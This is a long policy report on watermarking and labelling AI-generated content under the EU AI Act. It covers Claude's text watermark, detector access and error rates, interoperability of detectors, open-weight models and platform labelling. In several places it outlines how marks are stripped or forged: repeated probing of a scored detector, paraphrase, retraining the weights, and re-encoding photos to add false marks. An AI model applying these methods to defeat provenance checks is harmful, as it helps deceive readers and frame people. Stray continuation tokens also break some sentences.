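| Claude's text has no hidden characters or extra tokens | Public test: inspect the characters and count the tokens | Outside checks support Anthropic |
| This type of watermark makes text worse | Public test: compare answers from open-weight models | No measurable effect on prose, a small loss in code on one of two models |
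| Claude's own watermark makes its answers worse | Company access: matching answers with and without the mark | No published data |
| Claude's watermark is easy, or impossible, to remove | Company access: editing tests with Claude's detector | Similar marks survive light edits but weaken under paraphrase |
| People's own writing gets flagged after Claude edits it | Company access: detector results for edited human texts | Anthropic acknowledges the problem, but the rate is unknown |
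| The watermark identifies users | Independent audit of the keys | None that outsiders can check |

Researchers with access to the detector through the private preview can now run some of these tests. They can paraphrase Claude's answers and count how many the detector still flags, or have Claude proofread human essays and count how many the detector flags afterward.

The preview might also help researchers test whether watermarking makes text worse. On the six older models with unreliable marks, a researcher could set the temperature very slightly off its default. If the detector then no longer found the mark, the researcher could compare nearly equivalent answers with and without it. The comparison would work only if Anthropic's software actually leaves the watermark out at that setting, and it would reveal little about newer models.

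No accredited auditor exists to check for tracking. The AI Office supervises Claude's marking and could demand access to the system, but it has many other tasks, so users can't count on it for a routine audit.

### Five proposals

Nemecek and colleagues make five proposals to close these gaps:

1. Providers should publish matching answers with and without the watermark. They should also offer a detector that reports a score, and disclose which scores count as a match.
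2. Providers should disclose their watermark's configuration and strength. If it switches off for predictable text, they should state the threshold and how much of each type of content falls below it.
3. Accredited auditors should examine how providers manage their keys. Providers should publish their detectors' error rates and give people a way to dispute a result that doesn't depend on the provider alone.
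4. Everyone should use the same test protocol, with separate results for each language and type of content.
5. Providers should agree on a common interface through which a person can submit a text and receive a score from each company's detector.

A company can carry out the first two proposals on its own, but the others need an auditor, an agreed protocol or cooperation between providers. The Code already covers part of the fifth proposal by requiring signatories to link their watermark detection by February 2027, but it doesn't require a score with stated error rates.

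### The case against full disclosure

With most text watermarks, publishing the secret key would let anyone produce marked text without using the model, for example to make a rival's article look AI-generated. If many people did this, a positive result would be little evidence that the model wrote a text. None of the five proposals requires providers to publish their keys, and some newer watermarks have a separate public key that lets people check a text but not forge the mark.

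A detector that reports a score also helps attackers. Someone who wants to remove the mark can change a few words, see whether the score falls and repeat until the detector no longer flags the text. A yes-or-no answer gives them less guidance. Publishing large numbers of matching answers could also help outsiders work out which words the key makes more likely. A provider could reduce both risks by limiting the number of queries or giving this material only to auditors and researchers.

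Open access to a detector can also harm people who have done nothing wrong, which OpenAI gave as a reason for withholding its text watermark in 2024. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector that checks a million human-written essays wrongly flags about 10,000 of them. OpenAI also worried about non-native speakers, who rely more heavily on AI writing tools. When it introduced a text watermark for the EU in October 2026, it gave researchers access to the detector first, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

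These are good reasons to keep keys secret and restrict access to detectors, but they hardly apply to the watermark's configuration or its error rates. Nemecek and colleagues argue that publishing the configuration reveals nothing about the key and doesn't make removal easier, since an attacker can paraphrase a text without knowing the configuration.

OpenAI has shown that a provider can publish error rates. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the company's detector finds about 80% of marked 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%. Detection falls to 17% when a quarter of the words are changed, which is much lower than a promise to survive "light editing" might suggest. The figures come from OpenAI's own tests, but researchers with access to the detector can try to reproduce them.

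## How can a person check whether something is marked?

The European Commission requires a matching means of detection for every mark, so a provider can't comply with Article 50(2) by marking alone. A company that launches a model with watermarked text and only promises a detector for later doesn't comply in the meantime. A provider may rely on another company's detector, but must make sure it meets the legal requirements.

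### What a provider must offer

Bontcheva and colleagues allow signatories of the Code to offer detection in three forms, alone or together:

- a public specification from which anyone can build a detector;
- software that people run themselves;
- an online service.

Any validator can already read the signed metadata in the Lyon start-up's picture of a flooded street, because C2PA's specification is public. The start-up must also provide a way to detect the watermark, since each marking technique needs its own means of detection. It will probably choose an online service for this, to keep the software away from attackers.

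Checking is normally free. A signatory may charge a reasonable fee only if its system has fewer than a million monthly users, the detector is expensive to run, and a single user sends an unusually large number of requests. Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups never pay, however much they check. A small provider could therefore face high costs if a news agency ran every incoming picture through the provider's detector.

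The detector must be open to the general public if the public may see the content. A company whose system writes reports for a closed group of engineers can limit the detector to those engineers if safeguards keep the reports within the group.

People sometimes check files they need to keep secret, such as leaked recordings. The signatory must therefore delete an upload immediately after the check and may not use it for anything else, with narrow exceptions such as preventing abuse. It may keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for a limited time.

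The detector's result must be easy to understand and, where feasible, show whether it comes from metadata, a watermark or another technique. On request, the person can download a digitally signed copy of the result, with a hash of the file, an identifier for the detector and the time of the check. A newsroom can use this download to prove later which file it checked and what result it got. The Code doesn't require the download to include a score or an error rate.

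A signatory that replaces its detector must ensure that the new one still recognises older marks. If a signatory closes down, it must give any detector it developed itself to the authorities, but it does not have to give it to the public. People might then be unable to check the company's old pictures for a watermark themselves.

### Why text detectors can stay closed

Under the Code by Bontcheva and colleagues, signatories may restrict the watermark detector for free-form text to verified experts with a legitimate need, because its results may be misleading or uncertain. These experts include regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational institutions. The restriction must end when more reliable detectors become the state of the art, but the Code sets no date.

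This exception is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's Guidelines, which require detection to be available to anyone who may be exposed to the content. Almost everyone reads text from chatbots, and free-form text has no metadata that the public could check instead. The best justification is that the Act requires only what is technically feasible, and that a poor detector can do harm when inexperienced people use it.

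The exception is also limited, because signatories may restrict access only "to the extent that" detection is less reliable and robust. A watermark is much easier to detect in a 5,000-word report than in a 200-word product review, so a provider could open its detector to the public for long texts and restrict it for short ones. An authority could reasonably ask a provider why it hasn't done so.

Anthropic uses the exception for Claude. Its text detector is available only to eligible organisations, so a member of the public cannot use it to check whether Claude wrote a letter. Anthropic does offer the public a tool for checking files, such as a diagram that Claude drew. According to Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*, the tool looks for signed metadata in formats such as PNG and JPEG, and the file never leaves the user's device.

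### First exposure

Article 50(5) requires that people receive the information by the time of first exposure. For an invisible mark, the European Commission interprets this as the moment when they open the detector. Under this interpretation, a person who looks at the flooded-street picture without opening the detector has not yet been "exposed" to it.

The special reading for invisible marks leaves Article 50(5) with little to add, and it conflicts with the Guidelines' general chapter on that provision. There, the Commission applies the duty to each output and to every person who is reasonably likely to encounter it. The Commission also says that information isn't clear if people can easily miss it, for example when it is hidden under layers of menus. An invisible mark that people can read only on another website is even easier to miss.

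The practical objection is that most people will never check. Route Fifty's *AI and the new rules of digital trust* (2026) notes that even traditional watermarks, such as those in paper and banknotes, informed only people who stopped to look. Google's figures suggest that people rarely do. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Google's watermark was on more than 100 billion images and videos, while people had used the verification feature in the Gemini app 50 million times, or about once for every 2,000 marked items. By October, Google counted a million checks a day.

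The ratio is only a rough guide, because many marked pictures are never shared and some of the checks were on unmarked pictures. A mark can also be useful without everyone checking for it, since one fact-checker can establish the origin of a picture that millions have seen. Platforms can also read marks automatically and display labels, which would reach people who never use a detector.

### Which detector to use

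Someone who receives the flooded-street picture in a family chat doesn't know which generator made it. If the metadata is gone, they have to guess whose watermark detector to try. Before the AI Act became law, Srinivasan (2024) wrote that a developer can build a detector only for its own watermark, so finding every watermark requires coordination. IPTC confirms that people checking for watermarks currently have to try each system in turn.

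The number of detectors could be large. According to GeekWire, 82 organisations had signed the Code's section on marking by August 2026. There could be fewer than 82 detectors, because some providers share a watermark and the European Commission also lets companies that make models or marking tools sign. There could also be more, because providers that haven't signed need detectors too.

Trying many detectors also produces more false alarms. If a person runs an unmarked text through 82 separate detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 1% and independent errors, the chance that at least one reports a mark is

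1 − 0.99⁸² ≈ 56%

To keep the combined false-positive rate at 1%, each detector would need a rate of about 0.012%. This is realistic for many image watermarks, whose developers often aim for much lower rates. But a text detector that strict would miss most short marked texts.

### Three ways to connect the detectors

Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. Bontcheva and colleagues describe three main ways to do this and accept any other that works about as well.

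The first is query routing. Providers agree on a common interface, so a person uploads the picture once and software passes it to the relevant detectors and combines their results. Each company can keep its own watermark and secret keys. However, if nothing in the picture indicates where it came from, the software may have to send it to dozens of companies, which is slow, exposes a confidential picture to many servers and raises the chance of a false alarm.

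A signpost avoids most of these queries. It is a small, publicly readable mark in the content that indicates which detector to use. But attackers can read it too, which makes it easier to remove or forge. If someone removes the signpost, the main watermark may survive, but people must again try one detector after another. A forged signpost can send them to the wrong detector, which finds nothing. Short texts also have little room for a second signal.

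The third option is a shared detector, run by a group of signatories and open to any other signatory. This is the simplest option for the public, and small providers can share the cost. But the members have to provide confidential details of their watermarks for the detector, and a security breach or an outage could affect all of them. If they also use the same watermark, an attack that removes it from one company's pictures probably works on the other companies' pictures too.

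The option a signatory chooses must include safeguards against misuse and must not weaken other watermarks in the content. Signatories that use routing must first read a signpost, if there is one, to avoid needless queries. The Code doesn't require signatories to choose the same option, so people may still have several places to start a check after February.

The February date comes from the Code and appears in neither the Act nor the Omnibus, though the law firm Paul Weiss presents it as a deferral of the obligations under Article 50(2). A provider that hasn't signed the Code must already make its detector interoperable as far as technically feasible. But an authority could hardly insist that linking to other detectors was feasible for non-signatories in December while letting signatories wait until February.

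### Detectors open to the public

The closest thing to a shared detector so far is Google's SynthID Detector, which opened to everyone in early October 2026. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao as covered, with Apple to follow. EBU Spotlight, a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, surveyed the other companies' tools in late summer. Together with Anthropic's file checker, the main public tools are:

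| Detector | Whose content it covers | Types of content | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao | Images, video, audio | SynthID watermark |
| OpenAI's tool | OpenAI | Images, audio | SynthID watermark, signed metadata |
| Meta's tool | Meta | Images, video, audio | Meta's Content Seal watermark |
| TikTok's tool | ByteDance apps such as TikTok and CapCut | Images, video | Watermark, signed metadata |
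| Anthropic's tool | Anthropic | Files such as PNG, JPEG and SVG | Signed metadata |

None of these tools checks free-form text.

Google's portal covers several companies because they use the same watermark, so it doesn't help with content from companies that use a different one. Someone who suspects that Meta's generator made a picture still has to visit Meta's site. The portal may also leave out some of Google's partners. According to Search Engine Journal, Google also named the voice company ElevenLabs as a partner in July, but the portal's list doesn't include it. To count as a shared detector under the Code, the portal would also have to be open to any signatory that wanted to join.

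Rijo reports that users of Google's portal have to sign in, that daily limits apply, and that the terms forbid bulk checks by software. The Code entitles a news agency to unlimited free checks, so Google has to offer it another means of access. The portal deletes each upload once the result is ready but keeps a signature of the file for 24 hours. The Code allows providers to retain minimal data for security and to prevent abuse, so whether keeping the signature complies depends on what it reveals and how Google uses it.

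If the portal finds a mark, an AI model that uses SynthID probably generated or edited the file. For audio and video, the portal also shows which segments carry the mark. Google says the detector can, in very rare cases, report a mark in content that never had one.

A negative result doesn't rule out AI. The content may have lost its mark, come from a company that the portal doesn't cover, or be older than the company's use of the watermark.

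Marks get lost in everyday use. When EBU Spotlight photographed a screen showing a picture made with Google's AI, the detector didn't recognise it. EBU Spotlight also cites a Reuters analysis from July in which Meta's tool failed to identify some of Meta's own pictures after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can remove the signal. Because marks can be lost, OpenAI designed its tool not to give a definite result when it finds neither metadata nor a watermark.

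Nvidia also has a forensic video detector that doesn't need marks. It is meant for broadcasters, news agencies and content moderators, but anyone can try a demo. EBU Spotlight got mixed results with it.

### How often a positive result is right

How far to trust a positive result depends not only on the detector's error rates but also on the base rate, the share of the checked texts that really carry the mark. With p for the base rate, the share of positive results that are right is

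(true-positive rate × p) / (true-positive rate × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p))

Take the true-positive rate of 39% that Nemecek and colleagues measured for texts of 200 tokens, at a false-positive rate of 1%. If someone checks 10,000 such texts, the outcome depends on how many are marked:

| | 20% are marked | 1% are marked |
|---|---|---|
| Marked texts | 2,000 | 100 |
| Marked texts that the detector finds | 780 | 39 |
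| Unmarked texts that it wrongly flags | 80 | 99 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 91% | 28% |
| Share of negative results that are wrong | 13% | 0.6% |

Both columns use the same detector. In the second, almost three out of four texts it flags as marked would be unmarked, because there are so many more unmarked texts to flag by mistake.

Reducing false alarms does more to make a positive result reliable than finding more of the marked texts. If 1% of texts are marked and a detector found 80% of them at the same false-positive rate, still only 45% of positive results would be correct. With a true-positive rate of 39%, cutting the false-positive rate to 0.04% would make about 91% of positive results correct. But the stricter threshold needed for this would also make the detector miss more marked texts.

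The base rate depends on how people use the detector. A university that screens every essay will probably have a lower base rate than one that checks only essays that already look suspicious. Screening every essay also exposes each student repeatedly to the risk of a false alarm. If the false alarm rate is 1% and errors are independent, a student who never uses AI and submits 30 essays has about a 26% chance of being flagged at least once.

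### When AI has edited someone's own writing

The student from Portugal mentioned earlier wrote her own essay and had a chatbot polish it. If her university's detector flags the essay, checking again won't help her, because the essay does contain the mark.

Axios points out that the same could happen to a press office that has Claude clean up or format its own releases. Providers may mark even exempt edits, so a mark doesn't prove that the AI made substantial changes.

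It is also unclear how often detectors flag text that mixes human and AI writing. The usual false-positive rate applies only to text with no watermark, and Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for mixed text. Google's published text detector has a third result, "uncertain", which reflects doubt better than a forced yes or no. But a short text written entirely by AI may also produce that result.

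Knowing which sentences carry the mark would help the student more. The Code allows detectors to report what share of the content is AI-generated and where it appears, but doesn't require this. For text, such detail would be less reliable than the overall result, since each passage contains fewer tokens than the whole essay.

The student can defend herself by asking the university for the signed download and comparing its hash with that of the file she submitted. If the hashes differ, the university checked a different version, though the difference could just be a harmless change of format. She can also ask how long the checked text was and what false-positive rate the provider reports for that length. Her drafts and the document's version history may be the best evidence, because they show how the essay developed, which a watermark can't.

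An accused student may not be able to run the detector herself. Signatories must give access to experts, a group that includes educational institutions but not accused students. The university can test as many versions of her essay as it likes, while she depends on the university or an independent researcher for a second check. Opening text detectors to everyone would remove this imbalance, but it would also let many more people accuse others on weak evidence. A better compromise would be to let accused people check the disputed text.

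The Code's rules for providers include no procedure for contesting a result. If the student can substantiate a fault in the detector, a provider that has signed the Code must follow it up and correct it. She can also complain to a market surveillance authority, which examines whether the provider complies with the AI Act but doesn't decide who wrote an essay. Nemecek and colleagues criticise the provider's control over the whole process, from calibrating the detector to deciding who may use it and handling disputes about the results. The university still decides the student's case under its own rules on misconduct and appeals.

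## Which providers mark their output, and can open-weight models be covered?

A detector can find only marks that a provider has added. The European Commission's list of organisations that have signed the Code is the closest thing to a register of companies that have promised to add these marks. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026. The list of 18 November has 266, of which 103 signed the section on marking, 219 signed the section on visible labels, and 56 signed both.

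### Who has signed and who hasn't

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft have signed the marking section. So have Mistral, Cohere and Aleph Alpha, which develop language models, and Black Forest Labs, which develops image generators. Other signatories include Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters, and the voice company Resemble.ai.

Some of the 103 signatories don't sell chatbots or image generators. The European Commission also accepts companies that make marking or detection tools. Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council signed too, perhaps because an organisation that builds an AI system for its own use can count as a provider. In July, about half the signatories were small and recently founded companies. A handful of large companies probably produce most AI content, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how much of it carries a mark.

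Several well-known developers don't appear on the November list:

- for images, Midjourney, Adobe and Stability AI;
- for video, Runway and Kuaishou;
- for voice and music, ElevenLabs and Suno;
- for chatbots and general-purpose models, xAI, Amazon, Apple, Alibaba and DeepSeek;
- for social media and editing apps, ByteDance.

No major Chinese AI developer has signed under its own name, though the computer maker Lenovo signed both sections.

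These companies must still comply with Article 50(2) if they offer generative systems in the EU, and some of them mark their output or have joined a marking scheme. ByteDance has its own detector, ElevenLabs and Apple are SynthID partners, and Adobe helped found C2PA. The clearest practical difference is that signatories of the Code must link their watermark detectors by February 2027. Companies outside the Code have not promised to do this, so people may have to check their pictures separately.

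xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI, shows that a company can reject the Code and still respond to the law. According to IT之家's *xAI为Grok生成的文本添加隐形水印，响应欧盟AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company announced an invisible watermark for text from its Grok models, starting on 7 November, and gave the AI Act as the reason. The watermark works through the choice of tokens. It covers seven models in the company's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses them, in every region of the world. A customer's administrator can turn it off for individual models.

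China and California also require companies to mark AI content. China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require visible labels on many kinds of AI content and an entry in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. They encourage watermarks but don't require them. California's AI Transparency Act requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, and to offer a free detection tool. In 2025, California's lawmakers moved the act's start date to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply. The three sets of rules differ in some details. For example, California's law doesn't cover text, and both China and California require more information in the mark than the EU does. But a company that sells in all three markets can meet much of its duty in each with the same metadata and watermarks.

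### What the main providers apply

The table summarises the position in December 2026, based on the companies' announcements, EBU Spotlight's survey of detection tools and the outside tests described earlier. A dash in the last column means the only evidence is the company's own statements.

| Provider | Signed the marking section | What the provider says it applies | What outsiders have found |
|---|---|---|---|
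| Google | Yes | SynthID in images, video and audio; SynthID-Text in Gemini's text | The detector missed a photograph of a screen showing an AI picture; tests of the text method used open-weight models, not Gemini |
| OpenAI | Yes | SynthID and signed metadata in images and audio; its own watermark in ChatGPT's text in the EU | Researchers can test the text detector, but the published error rates are OpenAI's |
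| Anthropic | Yes | Signed metadata in files such as PNG and JPEG; a version of SynthID-Text in Claude's text worldwide | No hidden characters in the text |
| Meta | Yes | Content Seal in images, video and audio | Meta's tool missed some of Meta's own pictures after cropping |
| ByteDance | No | Watermark and signed metadata in images and video from apps such as TikTok and CapCut | – |
| xAI | No | Watermark in text from Grok models through the API | – |
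| Nvidia and Kakao | No | SynthID | – |

Text watermarking has changed most since the summer. In August, Nemecek and colleagues described SynthID-Text as the only sampling-based watermark in use at consumer scale. OpenAI and xAI have since introduced text watermarks too. IT之家 reports that Andrew Curran, who comments on AI policy, said after xAI's announcement that only ChatGPT in North America still produced text without an invisible watermark. His claim can be true only of the large commercial chatbots, because a language model running on a laptop produces unmarked text unless the software that runs it adds a mark.

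Detection has lagged behind marking. On 2 December, the day the transition period ended, Byrne reported that large technology companies were struggling to let people check whether text came from their tools. Scott Aaronson was disappointed with the tools but "gratified" that the law had passed.

The Code requires signatories to put both signed metadata and a watermark in images, while Anthropic's public file checker looks for signed metadata. If Claude's pictures have no watermark, Anthropic could argue that they don't need one, because Claude typically draws a diagram by writing code, which ordinary software then turns into a picture. The European Commission excludes source code from the marking rule, along with content produced by simple data processing, such as a rendered frame. But the argument is weaker for a finished PNG that people will look at than for the code behind it, and an authority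 may not accept it.

### Audits of real output

Most of the table is based on what companies say about themselves. The best baseline for what they actually do is *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig), which examined 50 widely used image generators in 2025 and found that only a minority of the providers had adequate marking. None of them was breaking Article 50(2), since it didn't yet apply, but the industry still had a lot of work to do little more than a year before the rule took effect.

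The outside tests since the summer are much narrower. EBU Spotlight tested a few public detectors, Reuters examined Meta's, and Nemecek and colleagues tested a method instead of a commercial product. These tests reveal particular weaknesses, but nobody can use them to estimate what share of generators now comply.

Repeating the 2025 survey would be easier today, at least for images. Signed metadata follows a public standard, so an auditor can download pictures and read the metadata directly. If all of 59 randomly chosen pictures from a generator carry valid metadata, the auditor can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the generator's pictures do, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. For 50 generators, that would take 2,950 pictures.

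Watermarks are harder to audit because the auditor needs each provider's detector. In 2025, few providers had a public detector, so an outside survey could easily miss a watermark. Now that every mark must have a detector, a missing detector is itself evidence of a problem.

The auditor also has to consider where the test is run, which product is used and when the system was launched. OpenAI introduced its text watermark for the EU, so unmarked ChatGPT text generated in the US doesn't show whether the company complies in the EU. The same model may produce marked text in a company's own app and unmarked text through its API. Older products needed no marks before 2 December, so tests from the autumn are hard to interpret without each system's launch date.

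Not every hidden signal counts as a mark. Nemecek and colleagues report that in 2025 people found invisible Unicode characters in ChatGPT's output and suspected covert marking. OpenAI said the characters were a byproduct of training. An auditor who treated them as a watermark would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was marking its text.

### When a start-up uses another company's model

Most companies that sell generative products didn't train the underlying models. Suppose a start-up in Tallinn sells a tool that writes cover letters, using another company's language model through an API. As the tool's provider, the start-up may rely on its supplier's watermark and detector but must be able to show that both comply with Article 50(2).

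Whether the start-up gets a watermark depends on its supplier. Anthropic marks Claude's text, and users cannot turn the watermark off. xAI marks text by default but lets customers turn the watermark off. OpenAI's API customers have to opt in. All three arrangements can be lawful for the model maker, because Article 50(2) binds the provider of the finished system. If the start-up uses OpenAI's API and forgets to opt in, the start-up is therefore the one that breaks the rule.

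A start-up that sells letters written by another company's model would struggle to add a watermark if the model maker doesn't. It is possible to buy a tool that marks pictures after they are generated, but most text watermarks are added while the model is choosing words, which happens on the model maker's servers. The start-up could use a second model to rewrite the finished letter with a watermark, but this would cost more and could make the wording worse.

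An off switch for the watermark is harder to defend when the customer uses a finished product unchanged. The Commission's example is a chatbot that a business connects to its processes without modifying it. The company that sells the chatbot remains its provider, so if the business turns off the watermark, the seller's own system produces unmarked text. The seller could justify the switch for output that needs no mark, such as code, but not for everything the chatbot writes.

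Once the watermark is switched on, the start-up still has to check that it works. If the start-up has signed the Code, it can use its supplier's tests, but those may have covered long English essays, while the tool writes 250-word letters in Estonian. Cover letters are also full of standard phrases, which leave little room for a watermark. The tool may also damage the mark if it later translates the letter or replaces words to match a job advertisement, and only the start-up can test for that.

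The start-up also depends on its model supplier for detection. If the supplier restricts its text detector to verified experts, a recruiter who receives one of the letters can't check it for a mark unless it comes as a PDF with signed metadata.

If the watermark fails, the authority will turn to the start-up. A good contract would require the supplier to share test results, keep the detector running and warn the start-up before changing the watermark. A two-person company can't negotiate such terms with a large laboratory, so it depends largely on the standard terms suppliers offer. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage model makers to provide a detector before they release a model. They also mention a possible EU repository of technologies that the AI Office and the AI Board have found to comply with the Code. A start-up could then choose a marking tool from the repository instead of having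 to judge the tool's quality itself.

California's act requires a provider that licenses its system to bind customers by contract to keep the system's ability to add hidden marks. If the provider learns that a customer has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has no equivalent requirement, so a European provider that knows a customer sells unmarked output can keep supplying it without breaking the marking rule.

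### Where the duty falls for open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer can't switch it off, update it or see what people make with it.

A free and open-source licence doesn't exempt a generative system from marking, but the European Commission treats components differently. Someone who releases only software, data, a tool or a model that isn't itself an AI system has no duty under Article 50. The same file of weights can therefore fall outside the rule on a download site and inside it as part of an app:

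| What happens to the weights | Who must mark the output |
|---|---|
| The developer publishes the weights alone | Nobody yet; the Commission encourages the developer to build in marking |
| The developer publishes them in a free, ready-to-use app under its own name | The developer |
| Another company builds an image website on them | That company |
| An advertising agency builds its own system on them for internal use | The agency, which must also label any deepfakes it publishes |

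It isn't always clear whether a developer has released a model or a system. Developers often publish weights with a short program that loads them and produces a sample picture. The program makes the model usable, which suggests that the package is a system, but its purpose may be only to show other developers how the model works. A developer who adds a graphical interface and invites the public to make pictures will find it hard to argue that the package is only a model.

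The law is least clear for a person who downloads a model's weights and builds a generator at home. The exclusion for personal use covers only deployers, and the definition of a provider includes individuals who develop a system and put it into service under their own name. Read literally, the law could require a hobbyist to watermark pictures that nobody else will see. Lawmakers probably did not intend this, and no authority could enforce it.

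Enforcement is difficult even where the duty is clear. If an app adds its watermark after the model has produced a picture, anyone who downloads the app can delete that step from the code. A sampling-based text watermark isn't part of the weights, so running them in another program removes it. Signed metadata can disappear in the same way. The original provider remains responsible for the app as released. Someone who removes the marking step and offers the modified app under a new name becomes the provider of a new system, but finding that person may be impossible.

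### Marks inside the weights

A developer can try to avoid this problem by training the model so that its ordinary output contains the mark. According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the first draft of the Code proposed that open-weight models have marking techniques "encoded in the weights during training", but the final version doesn't require this.

Stable Signature trains the last part of an image model's network to add the watermark, so there is no separate marking step to delete. A downloader can still change the weights, however. In *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024), Hu, Jiang and colleagues retrained that part until its images no longer carried the watermark, while preserving their visual quality. If an unmarked version of the same part is available, a downloader may be able to swap it in without any training.

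For text, a developer can train one model on another's watermarked writing so that it learns to prefer the same tokens. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that models can learn to do this, but that they lost the ability when further trained on ordinary text. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) examined how existing methods cope with common changes to a model, namely further training, merging it with another model, and storing its weights at lower precision, and concluded that the methods weren't durable.

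Many people download a model mainly to make these changes. A publisher may train it on its own articles to copy the house style, with no intention of removing a watermark. Because the new training rewards the model only for imitating the articles, the watermark can fade without anyone noticing.

Further training can make a text watermark useless even if it only partly removes the mark. In the earlier example of a favoured list, a 400-token text with 60% favoured tokens had a z-score of 4. If further training reduces the share to 52%, the score falls to 0.8, which is common in unmarked text. At that share, z = 0.04√T, so the detector would need 10,000 tokens to reach a score of 4 again, and few answers are that long.

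A company that retrains an open-weight model therefore can't rely on the tests its developer ran before release. It has to test the watermark again on the retrained version, or add its own in the software that runs the model. Adding its own is often better for a company that wants to comply, because the company controls that software and nobody else can delete the marking step.

### Should developers who release weights have to do more?

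One argument for a duty on developers is that release is the last point at which one organisation controls the model. A single watermark added by then could cover the output of thousands of small products whose makers know little about marking. Many users would leave it in place, because most people never change a program's default settings and someone making birthday invitations on a laptop has no reason to retrain the network. On this view, a removable mark is still useful because most AI content isn't part of a planned deception.

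The main problem with this argument is that people who want to deceive can remove the mark or use one of the unmarked models already in circulation, which cannot be recalled. A marking duty would then burden universities and volunteers while leaving the most harmful content unmarked. Some developers might also publish their models anonymously or outside the EU.

Built-in marks can also make false accusations easier. Someone with a model that uses Stable Signature could convert a genuine photograph into the model's compressed format, then use the marked part of the network to rebuild it. The result would look almost the same as the original but carry a watermark marking it as AI output. A company with a commercial generator can limit who uses its encoder, but once a model's weights are public, anyone can do this as often as they like. A positive result from such a watermark should therefore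 count as weaker evidence that an image is AI-generated.

The Code leaves partly open whether its commitments cover open-weight models. It allows companies that place models on the market separately from finished products to sign, and the commitments then apply to the model itself (Bontcheva et al.). A company such as Mistral or Black Forest Labs, which offers both finished products and downloadable weights, could sign for its products, its models or both. The Commission's list of signatories doesn't show which of these a company chose, so people who download a signatory's weights can't tell from the list whether the commitments cover those weights.

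Besides Article 50, the AI Act's rules on systemic risk could also lead to marking. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm, must assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission says marking at the model level may, where appropriate, be one of their measures. The AI Office could therefore press the developer of a very powerful open-weight model to include marking, but these rules wouldn't cover most small models, including many that can produce convincing fakes.

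Built-in marks disappear so easily that developers couldn't yet meet a duty to make them permanent. A more modest rule would require them to publish weights with software that adds a watermark by default, a working detector, and tests showing whether the mark survives common changes to the model. This would help companies that want to comply, and it would demand much less of developers than inventing a permanent mark.

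California will regulate the websites that distribute models. From 1 January 2027, its amended act forbids sites that offer model weights or source code for download from knowingly offering generative systems that don't add the required marks. Regulators can supervise a few large hosting sites more easily than thousands of developers, but people who download a model can still delete the marking step from their copy.

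## Do the marks reach people, and do they reduce deception?

Suppose someone uses a large commercial service to generate a realistic video of a burning railway station and posts it on a social network. The provider has put signed metadata and a watermark in the file, as the Code requires. Few viewers will run the video through a detector, so whether they learn that it came from AI depends mostly on the network. The signal can get lost or go unused at several points:

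1. The user may remove the marks before posting, or lose the metadata by accident, for example by recording the screen.
2. The network may not look for marks, or may look for a different kind from the one in the file.
3. It may find a mark but show no label, or put the label where people have to tap to see it.
4. It may drop the metadata when it compresses the video, so anyone who downloads the video and posts it elsewhere passes on only the watermark.
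5. Viewers may overlook the label or misunderstand it.

### What the law expects of platforms

Article 50 places no duty on a network that only distributes AI-generated content. In the Guidelines, the European Commission explains that online platforms and broadcasters are not deployers if they merely pass on what others have made. The Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and labels and to help people detect AI content, but they are not liable under the AI Act if they don't. Some companies both provide a generator and distribute content. Meta must mark pictures from its own generator, but the AI Act doesn't require Instagram to read the mark when someone posts one of those pictures.

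The person who posts the video often has no duty either, because the Act exempts personal use. The Digital Services Act partly fills this gap. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) explains that platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to elections or public security. Article 35(1)(k) of that act lists possible measures, including prominent markings on realistic fakes and an easy way for users to indicate that content is fake. A platform may choose other measures if they are reasonable, proportionate and effective. The Commission therefore probably could not prove a breach just by showing that a platform ignored a watermark. It would have to show that the platform's overall response to the risk was inadequate.

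*When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) cites the Commission's more specific advice on elections. The Commission recommends clear labels on synthetic content that looks authentic, and asks platforms to keep the label when users share the content on the same platform. Neither this advice nor Article 35(1)(k) mentions text, so large platforms have little legal reason to look for text watermarks.

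California has gone further. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that a state law requires large platforms to make information about a file's AI origin "conspicuously available".

Many platforms have promised to use the marks. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found nine platforms that say they detect AI content through signals added during production, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, let people appeal if their own work was wrongly labelled as AI-generated.

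### What happened to marked posts

The Washington Post tested these promises in October 2025 by posting one video from OpenAI's generator Sora on eight platforms with the default settings. The file contained valid signed metadata, which all eight platforms removed. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open.

Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, ran a larger test the same month, with similar results. It posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

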